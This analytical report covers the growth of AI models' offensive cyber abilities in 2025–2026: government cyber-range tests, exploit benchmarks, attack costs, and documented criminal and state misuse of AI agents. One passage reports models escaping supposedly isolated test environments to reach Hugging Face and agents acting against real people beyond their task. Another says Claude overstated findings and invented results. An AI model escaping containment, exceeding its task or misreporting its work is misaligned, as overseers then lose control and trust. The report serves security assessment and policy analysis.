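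| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

Small gains at each step add up, as in Murray and colleagues' model, and this attack has 32 steps. If all the steps were equally hard and an AI had one try at each, a 93 per cent chance of success per step would let it complete the attack about one time in ten, and a chance a little over 98 per cent would let it do so six times in ten. Real steps vary in difficulty and an AI can often retry, but the arithmetic helps explain how, between March and July, AI models went from getting halfway through the attack and never finishing to usually finishing.

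The labour cost of an exploit developer in Ablon and Bogart's study is about $805 a day, so 20 hours of work costs roughly $2,000. A model that succeeds three times in ten is cheaper than the specialist if each attempt costs less than $600, which is about seven times what AISI calculated for a run with Opus 4.6. For a model that succeeds six times in ten, the limit is $1,200. The wage figure is old, and neither side of the comparison includes the cost of choosing a victim and getting in. Even so, the gap is wide enough that the best models of mid-2026 were probably much cheaper than a person for this job.

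### Mythos Preview: exploiting flaws and finding them

Mythos Preview also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on AISI's expert-level narrow tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. It at first failed to complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's other range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned against reading much into that failure, because the model got stuck in the office part of the network before reaching the industrial equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

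Sceptics doubted that Mythos Preview was the leap Anthropic had announced, partly because GPT-5.5 seemed about as good and had been released without catastrophe. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It assessed finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits separately and reached different conclusions about them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index. Scores on the index had risen roughly linearly since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some early comparisons showed little difference between the two models, either because they used a weaker internal version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 or because they used benchmarks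 on which both models scored near the maximum.

A seven-month jump ahead of the trend is big but limited, because models would have reached the same level around the end of 2026 if the old trend had continued.

Models' ability to find flaws is harder to assess, because the best models were already close to the maximum score on every good benchmark for it. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations. The count was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. During the same period, Mythos Preview was released to selected companies, which used it to search their own software for flaws.

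However, Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models for that work, so the companies were searching much harder than before. May's count was about 3.6 times the baseline. If spending on the search rose by more than that, the average cost of finding a flaw went up. Only a comparison on a fixed budget could show whether Mythos Preview made finding flaws cheaper.

The best evidence against a leap in AI's ability to find vulnerabilities comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl is among the most heavily audited pieces of software, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several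 of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw that someone else has already found is easier than searching for one, so I put less weight on this claim than on the curl result.

Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. That could still save an attacker money, because someone has to check each suspected flaw, and a model that can write a working exploit does much of the checking itself.

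### ExploitBench and the open-weight models

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, is the most useful of these benchmarks for judging whether models can replace an exploit developer. It contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a description of each vulnerability and tries to write an exploit for it with the usual security protections switched on. It earns partial credit for each of 16 capabilities on the way to full control (arbitrary code execution).

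In the UK AISI / CAISI assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to the technology news site The Decoder, which took the figure from the assessment's chart. These scores understate the difference, because Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading American models achieved it on 20. Someone who needed a finished browser exploit would therefore have got nothing usable from Kimi K3 alone. A specialist might have been able to complete some of its partial exploits, but the benchmark does not test that.

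The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, so an ordinary customer would not have got the same results from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the exploits.

By the autumn the benchmark had become too easy, with OpenAI reporting that its GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent. Because the vulnerabilities had been public for some time, the model might have learned about them in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. On these, GPT-6 Astra achieved arbitrary code execution much more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less computation. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit. OpenAI was testing its own model, in a configuration that ordinary customers do not get, but using newer vulnerabilities addresses the concern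 about training data.

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in developing an exploit, and the score does not include the time or money spent. The benchmark also supplies the vulnerability, so it does not test whether the model can find one. A perfect score is good evidence that a model can turn a known vulnerability into an exploit on one very well-studied product. The two zero-days suggest that it can sometimes find vulnerabilities too.

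### How fast models improve, and how fast the price falls

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. At the revised rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, rather than almost threefold. Data on software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

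Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The test was also almost too easy to measure their limits. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The longest task takes 12 hours, while an exploit in Ablon and Bogart's study took 37 working days, about 25 times as long. We can't tell from this test whether a model that always finishes a 12-hour task could finish a 37-day project.

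The estimates of human time are also rough. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. On the other hand, AISI says the tests understate what newer models can do, because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies measure and charge for a model's work. This limit, a fortieth of the one on the ranges, allowed AISI to compare old and new models.

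As the best models improved, the abilities of older models became cheaper to get. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares open-weight models with company-controlled models that had performed about as well on narrow tasks a few months earlier. It averages prices over the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Earlier model | Price per task | Later open-weight model | Price per task | Time between releases |
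|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 5 months |

The price fell by more than half in one case and by a factor of about 45 in the other. Two pairs of models are too few to calculate a rate of decline, and the difference in price reflects competition between companies as well as technical progress. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open-weight models through other providers.

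The comparison also makes the cheaper models look better than they are, because it includes only tasks that they always solved. On The Last Ones, a full-length run cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model released seven months earlier. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, and might still never take over the network.

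The falling price per task helps attackers work at scale more than it improves the quality of any single tool. Ten thousand tasks cost $125,000 at $12.50 each and $2,800 at 28 cents each, a difference that matters a good deal to someone who wants to probe thousands of systems. The price of one task hardly matters to a state agency that used to pay $30,000 in labour for an exploit.

AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It made this estimate before any open-weight developer had matched the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose files Moonshot AI released in November, has since matched it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found that the model performed about as well on three new ranges as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in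 June. Those ranges have stronger security than The Last Ones, so Kimi K3.1 Pro showed much more ability than any open-weight model had shown in July. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

### The newest results

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges had contained a weak path that AISI had planted for the models to find. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted path, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review the design.

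The model was told only to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

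| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. All twelve attempts succeeded, so the cost of an attempt is close to the cost of a success. The true success rate could plausibly be as low as about 74 per cent, which would raise the expected cost of a success from $168 to roughly $230 if the median is a fair guide to the average. Attempts in November cost about twice as much as the £65 attempts in March, but they succeeded every time against a hardened network, whereas the March attempts never succeeded against a weakly defended one.

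*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) quotes AISI's account of models that formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Of the published tests, Zero Energy comes closest to testing the claim about research-capable models, because the models had to develop something new to get in. AISI also said the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

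Other results suggest that the models are less dependable against real products. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, set GPT-6 Astra to look for zero-days in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored between 14 and 17 per cent at each level. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels may not reflect how hard the challenges are for an AI model.

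GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on Irregular's end-to-end attack scenarios was 59 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI lists scores of 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 36.7 per cent for Mythos 5 on the same benchmark. Several testers using different targets found a large improvement between the spring and autumn of 2026. They disagree about how close the models are to a perfect score, probably because some targets are harder than others.

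### Do the tests measure uplift?

All of these results come from tests of a model working alone. To measure how much a model helps people, a researcher would give the same task to people with a model and to similar people without one, then compare how many succeed and how long they take. Beginners and experts would need separate comparisons.

The AISI tests are not trials of this kind, and Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models in the Zero Energy test could help a human attacker. Murray and colleagues did not run such a trial either, and their uplift figures are estimates. There is therefore much less evidence on who benefits than on what the models can do.

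AISI sorts its narrow tasks by human skill, from tasks for technical people with little knowledge of security up to tasks for experts with ten or more years of experience. Mythos Preview had a 73 per cent success rate at the top level, but we don't know how well a beginner would do with the same model. AISI's staff set up the target, connected the model to it and defined what would count as success. A beginner would have to do all this and also notice when the model was wrong.

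That gap shrinks as models need less direction. The instructions for Zero Energy contained only a goal, and the best models reached it every time. If an attacker needs only to state a goal and pay $168, their skill matters less than it did when Opus 4.6 got stuck halfway. I think this is the strongest evidence from the tests, though indirect, that more people could take part in such attacks.

Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year of penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses) in under three weeks, a speed-up of at least 17 times. This is only a rough comparison for skilled users, because the figure is the company's own estimate and no second team did the same work without AI. The estimate also comes from a team of professionals searching for flaws to fix. A criminal without the company's staff or its knowledge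 of the systems might gain much less.

### What the tests leave out

Nobody was defending the networks in AISI's early ranges, so the model could set off alarms without consequences. In March, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC noted that AI models' activity tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. For these reasons, AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it access.

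Zero Energy partly answers that objection, because its models succeeded against automated software that detects and blocks attacks on individual machines. But the test had no security team or AI system to investigate warnings and remove the intruder. In a real company, a security team would have 15.4 hours to notice a run of median length. A state group would also care whether the victim ever found out. The test ended when the model gained control, so it can't show whether the model could have stayed hidden for months.

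AISI lists other ways the range was easier than it should have been. A mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An important Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The goal was also narrow, so the models did not have to decide which data were worth stealing or learn how to operate unfamiliar machinery, as Sandworm did before the 2015 blackout.

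Zero Energy was also smaller and tidier than most real networks. It had no real users or forgotten old systems, and it ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage accounts. Old systems and careless users give an attacker more ways in, but a larger network has more dead ends, so it's hard to say whether a typical company would be an easier or a harder target, and we can't assume that $168 would be enough to take control of its network.

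Some of the omissions mean that a well-funded attacker with skilled staff could do better than the tests suggest. AISI says the results could improve with a larger budget, a person steering the model, or a better harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop). On The Last Ones, performance was still rising when the models reached the spending limit. The published prices cover only the use of the model, not the wages of whoever sets up the attack and checks the output.

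Between July and September 2026, several developers disclosed that models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. In OpenAI's case, models reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from an environment OpenAI believed was isolated. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in an incident at AISI went beyond their assigned task and acted against real people, and that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened its controls.

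## What have criminals and lone operators built with AI?

Real attacks are much less well documented than controlled tests. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic and Google. Anthropic can see what attackers asked Claude to do and what Claude did next, but it may miss what they did by hand or with another company's model. Google mostly studies victims' networks and the files attackers leave behind, so it has to infer what part AI played unless the attackers used its Gemini models.

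### The ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data in bulk and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes several clusters of attackers it suspects are affiliates. Each cluster seemed to have its own tools and habits, but Anthropic judged from their methods and goals that they belonged to the same overall operation.

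One affiliate specialised in attacking suppliers to reach their customers. It broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. It then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens for the cloud accounts of more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. An access token shows that a user has already logged in, so a thief may not need a password. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

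The 34 hours average about 50 minutes for each of the 40 companies, but that figure depends more on how many tokens the supplier held than on how much labour AI replaced. The affiliate copied the tokens from the supplier's own records, and copying 2,100 entries takes little more effort than copying 20. AI probably saved more time earlier, when the attacker had to work out how an unfamiliar system was put together.

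In another case, the attackers started with one developer's stolen token and controlled the victim's whole cloud environment about three hours later. Those three hours don't include the search for the token, and finding such tokens was a large project. One French-speaking operator, who used the name "frkoo" among others, ran ten rented servers that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials developers had left inside. This search and a similar one on the code-sharing site GitHub provided the initial access for most of the confirmed breaches linked to frkoo.

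People still chose the targets, reviewed the stolen data and turned it into money. Some of the attackers also tricked employees by phone and email. During the intrusions, they often gave the AI a general goal, such as getting data out of a list of systems, and let it explore, write its own scripts and try again until it succeeded. Anthropic says the operators may very often not have understood the systems they were stealing from.

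Someone who steals credentials can test whether they work without being able to check the code that stole them. CSIS's argument that beginners gain little from AI, because they can't tell when a model has written bad code, may therefore apply less to credential theft. But Frkoo's lack of skill still led them to expose the address of one of their own servers and several of their own secret tokens, which is the kind of mistake that helps investigators.

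The attackers took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

These kinds of crime existed before AI. Criminals already searched the internet for ways into networks, stole what they found and sold it or demanded a ransom, as Anthropic acknowledges. People used to have to understand each victim's systems to find the valuable data, but AI agents can now do that for many victims at once.

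### The hacktivist

In the spring of 2026 a single French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for political reasons, used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and the online services they relied on. The hacktivist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys.

This attacker built more of their own tools than the ShinyHunters affiliates did. One was an exploit for a previously undocumented vulnerability in WordPress, which many organisations use to run their websites. The exploit, a zero-day by the usual definition, gave the attacker administrator control without a valid password and worked on at least four sites. The attacker developed and debugged it with Claude in a single session, which included creating a test setup.

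The median exploit in Ablon and Bogart's study took 22 days to develop after someone found the flaw. The comparison is rough, because a flaw in website software can be much easier to exploit than one in a phone or a browser. Anthropic doesn't say how long the session lasted, or whether Claude or the attacker first noticed the flaw. Still, one person with an AI model made a working zero-day exploit and used it on real victims.

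The attacker also wrote implants to keep control of websites and a tool that captured the passwords people typed into those sites. On one media outlet's site, the attacker collected technical details from thousands of visitors' browsers while looking for the editors' accounts. From a platform for managing political campaigns, the attacker took about 140,000 records, some of which listed people's political opinions.

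The most elaborate thing the hacktivist built was a search platform called "fafsearch", not a tool for breaking in. It combined the stolen data with older leaks, including national health identifiers and records from breaches of justice systems, and held tens of millions of rows. The hacktivist put the results on the dark web, where anyone could look up people affiliated with the targeted political movement by name.

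Turning messy records from many sources into a search engine is ordinary software engineering, which AI agents do well whether or not the records are stolen. On the criminal side, Frkoo did something similar, building an online shop for stolen payment cards that included a map of the cardholders' addresses. In both cases, AI helped most visibly with using the data after the theft. A test of hacking ability would not measure that help, which accounts for much of the harm to the people in the database.

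The hacktivist chose the victims and decided what to publish. AI agents did much of the reconnaissance and code review, and some were assigned to check findings from other AI models, which would normally take an expert. Anthropic presents this as a case of AI turning low-level hacktivists into serious attackers. But it doesn't establish how skilled this person was beforehand, and someone who could manage a group of agents and build a working search platform may already have been a capable programmer. The case is therefore good evidence that one person can now do the work of several, but weaker evidence that a beginner can do so.

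### The zero-day of May 2026

On 11 May 2026 Google reported that, for the first time, it had found an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes prominent criminal groups planning together to attack many victims at once. Their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra login check after the password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems.

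Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped find the vulnerability and turn it into an exploit. Its main evidence is the style of the code. The script contained many explanatory comments, detailed help menus and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Criminals rarely write such explanations for each other, and software makers and security organisations normally assign severity scores only after somebody has reported a flaw. Google does not think the attackers used Gemini.

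The style is strong evidence that AI wrote the script but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google's case for AI's role in the discovery rests partly on the type of mistake. The tool's developer had written in an exception that contradicted the login check. Conventional scanners look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they tend to miss mistakes like this, where the program runs exactly as written. Language models are better than scanners at noticing that code doesn't do what its developer meant, but so are experienced human reviewers, who would have been the obvious people to find this flaw before capable models existed.

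The exploit was limited as a weapon because an attacker still needed a valid username and password for each victim, although criminals can buy those. Errors in how the criminals implemented the exploit probably also interfered with its use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, which was then fixed. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that the company's discovery "may have prevented" the planned attack, so both Google's actions and the criminals' mistakes may have contributed to the failure.

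This case is weak evidence that AI makes zero-days cheaper, because nobody has published how long the exploit took to make, how many people worked on it or what they spent. It does show that criminals could make a zero-day with AI's help instead of buying one from a broker, though the one they made was unreliable.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said that for every zero-day Google could trace to AI, there were probably many more like it. He may well be right, because anyone can delete the comments and the invented score before using an exploit. Google is therefore most likely to catch careless users, whose exploits may be worse than average.

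The same Google report describes PROMPTSPY, an implant for Android phones that uses a small Gemini model while it is running to interpret the victim's screen and decide where to tap. This could help it work on phones and apps that its makers never tested, a gain in quality that no other case here offers. Google did not say who made it, and found no apps containing it in its official app store. Because the implant relied on a commercial model, Google was able to interfere by disabling the accounts and other resources behind the operation.

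### A campaign in under six hours

Google's September 2026 report describes an attack that took less than six hours from planning to theft. According to *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026), an attacker who was probably after money first broke into an organisation's cloud systems. From there, the attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents to build a system that scanned other organisations and collected their credentials. It compromised thousands of them.

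The agents ran the scans and handled errors on their own. They also kept switching between network addresses that belonged to the first victim, so the traffic looked legitimate. ITPro reports that this let the attacker work at a speed and scale usually associated with larger groups with more resources.

The six hours may not include breaking into the first organisation or writing the agents' instructions, which were ready in advance. Writing good instructions can take many attempts, but anyone with a working set can reuse it. A second campaign might then take less than six hours in total, even if the first took weeks to prepare.

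Google's researchers thought the agents' speed and independence mattered more than their methods, which were not new, according to CyberInsider. *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) similarly describes attackers adding AI to what they already did. Google also found a server, apparently left exposed by its operator, running an AI system that could sort and check more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. A person checking one a minute would need about ten 40-hour weeks. An ordinary script could also have done much of this work, so it is hard to tell how much AI added beyond plain automation.

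Anthropic's report describes a similarly fast campaign that failed more clearly. A Russian-speaking criminal, who had earlier stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and hoped to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it, turned to attacking AI companies. The main goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. After finding one approach that worked, the attacker tried it with small changes on roughly thirty companies in about four days. AI made it easy to repeat a successful attack on similar targets, but the attacker tried more than a dozen routes to the unreleased model and every one failed.

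### Autumn 2026

In September Google said it had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system to attack real targets, but by 16 November it had. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that Google named "exploit_agent". When a software maker publishes a fix, the system identifies the flaw it repairs, writes an exploit for that flaw and uses it without human approval. Google believes no person took part in any stage of the intrusion. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

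Google identified the attackers only as Russian speakers, from comments in their code, so they could be criminals or work for a government. "No human" applies only to the attack, since people still had to set up the system and supply API keys. Google has not said how long that took.

The system exploits flaws that already have a fix, so its victims are organisations that haven't installed the fix yet. Organisations usually take weeks to months to do so, according to Just Security. For this kind of attack, writing an exploit in a day rather than a month saves labour and also brings in more victims, because nearly all of the organisations are still exposed after a day, while many have installed the fix after a month.

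After the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, fixed two vulnerabilities on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. AI had probably written them, and most didn't work. An automated system can try bad exploits until it finds a good one, but failed attempts leave evidence, and Google's analysts found that tools like exploit_agent gave up stealth for speed. That may not matter to a criminal attacking thousands of websites, but it would matter to a spy who needs to stay inside one ministry for a year.

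Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports that, in another case from the autumn, one hacker allegedly used autonomous agents to break into more than 100 companies' websites. Researchers estimated that the campaign cost about $5,000. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026), which describes the hacker as Chinese-speaking, gives the cost as $50 in its headline. The two figures agree if $50 is the average per website. If the $5,000 covers the whole campaign, that average is the cost per successful break-in, including the cost of failed attempts. It probably leaves out the hacker's time, and breaking into a company's public website may be worth far less than breaking into its internal network.

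In November a single attacker in Taiwan used AI agents to steal emergency dispatch records from Taipei and collect data from organisations in three countries, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). A month later Microsoft linked a tool called CyberStrikeAI to an attack on an internet provider. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the intruder reached subscriber records and put implants on three servers within 13 minutes. The 13 minutes cover the spread between servers, and preparing the attack could have taken much longer. But a security team that responded half an hour after the first warning would have found all three servers already compromised.

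### Sophisticated tools or faster ordinary crime?

The five cases with the most detail differ in what the attackers built and in what AI improved.

| Case | Main things built | Clearest gain |
|---|---|---|
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Credential-collecting software; a shop for stolen cards | Speed and scale |
| Hacktivist | A zero-day exploit; implants; a search platform | Scale, and possibly participation |
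| Criminal zero-day | A zero-day exploit, probably with errors in its use | Unclear |
| Six-hour campaign | An automated system for stealing credentials | Speed and scale |
| exploit_agent | A system that turns software fixes into exploits | Speed |

Exploit_agent comes closest to being a sophisticated tool, because it automates work that used to need an exploit developer, but the exploits it produces are for known flaws. The hacktivist's WordPress exploit was new and worked, but it attacked a single product and gave control of websites. Nobody has shown that the criminal zero-day that Google reported worked on a victim. None of the five cases involved a tool for sabotaging physical equipment, like Sandworm's 2016 malware, or one that had to stay hidden for years.

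Anthropic says none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique. The hacktivist's zero-day is consistent with this, since a new flaw can allow a familiar kind of attack. Anthropic's statement fits less well with its claim that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individuals. The criminal cases support that claim for the number of victims one person can handle, but give it little support for the quality of the tools, because most of the attackers got in with stolen credentials or through known weaknesses.

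An attack can involve AI without having been built with much help from it. Google's May report describes TeamPCP, a criminal group that hid a credential-stealing program in popular open-source software and made money from the stolen secrets through ransomware and extortion gangs. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that the group later adapted its malware to manipulate AI coding assistants and AI security scanners. This shows that criminals now target AI products, but it isn't evidence that AI made the malware cheaper to write.

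More AI autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm. A person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches Anthropic investigated. Anthropic argues that autonomy mainly reduces the labour and skill each campaign needs, while what a successful attack brings in stays much the same. Victims once too small to bother with then become worth attacking.

The website campaign suggests how large that effect could be. Suppose a specialist needs a working day to break into one company's website. At the $805 a day that an exploit developer cost in Ablon and Bogart's study, a criminal would lose money on any site that brought in less. At $50 a site, the break-even point falls to $50, provided the hacker's own time costs little. A small business whose data would sell for $200 wasn't worth a specialist's day of work, but it can no longer rely on that for protection.

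## What have state groups gained from AI so far?

Cheaper break-ins help state groups less than they help criminals, since most state groups already employ people who can break in. AI could still let a state group do things it couldn't do before, or do the same work with fewer people.

Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* describes how, in early 2025, groups linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran used models such as Gemini to fix code, research vulnerabilities and develop tools. They mostly failed to get past the models' safeguards or to achieve anything new. By September, a Chinese group was using AI agents to carry out most of an espionage campaign.

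### The Chinese campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

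People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack and deciding which data to take. Claude did the rest, which Anthropic estimates at 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

| Task | Claude's time | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and using it to get in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Copying and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

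In these examples people account for about 3 to 5 per cent of the time. Anthropic puts the human share of the whole campaign at 10 to 20 per cent of the effort. If it measures effort by time, people accounted for more of the time in other parts of the campaign, probably including checking results. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The group had to check everything Claude reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

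If the estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is right, the group would have needed only a tenth to a fifth of the usual staff. That probably overstates the reduction in staff, because an agent that can run all night will try many things an experienced hacker would skip, and all of them count as work the AI did. The estimate also seems to leave out the people who built the system that ran the agents. Anthropic says the group seems to have passed its access to other teams afterwards, and the estimate doesn't cover their work either.

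GTG-1002 built very little that could be called a weapon. It relied overwhelmingly on freely available hacking tools, and its own programming went mainly into connecting them to Claude. The campaign is therefore good evidence of the speed and scale of espionage, but little evidence of what it costs to build a sophisticated tool. Only a handful of the group's 30 attempts succeeded, but because it used public tools, it had no secret exploit to lose when an attempt failed.

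Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other security teams could use to look for the group on their own networks. Security researchers criticised these omissions, and some doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic described. Anthropic bases its estimate on the volume and timing of requests to Claude, which only Anthropic can see. The company has a commercial interest in making its model look capable, although it was also admitting that a foreign government's hackers had got past its safeguards.

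### Russian spies and the upkeep of malware

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006, and includes technical indicators. The company considers its findings consistent with public reporting that links the attacker to Midnight Blizzard, which is a weaker claim than saying the two are the same. Western governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

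The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The attackers showed a particular interest in military drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied its components. They also took email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

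Unlike GTG-1002, this Russian group had a substantial collection of its own tools, including two families of Windows implants, software for attacking phones and a program that stole saved passwords. Such tools need constant upkeep, because an implant is of little use against a security company's customers once the company's product can detect it. The group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, keep revising it until they didn't.

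Anthropic does not say how often this happened or how long each revision took, so this example of the saving relies on invented numbers. Suppose security products catch an implant twice a month and a developer needs three days each time to change and test it. At the $805 a day from Ablon and Bogart's study, upkeep costs about $58,000 a year. If an agent makes each revision for $100, including the time of the person who checks it, upkeep costs $2,400 a year.

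For an active spy, the time saved on repairs may matter more than the money. The implant is out of action for 72 days a year if each repair takes three days, but for two days a year if an AI agent makes each repair in two hours.

Defenders' work doesn't get easier in the same way, because they still have to find each new version before they can block it. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, and that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders develop them. This argument is strongest for products that recognise malware by a file's contents. A product that watches how programs behave may still catch a rebuilt implant, because the implant still has to copy files and send them somewhere.

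Rebuilding also can't make an exploit work again once the victim has installed a fix for the vulnerability it uses. The attacker then needs a different vulnerability. An agent that keeps implants usable can therefore sharply cut the cost of maintaining them, but it doesn't reduce the cost of replacing exploits unless other agents can find new vulnerabilities.

Well-equipped espionage groups already did most of what AI did here. Before AI, they built their own tools and replaced those that defenders detected. People still chose the targets and adjusted the agents' instructions when necessary. Anthropic emphasises the gain in speed.

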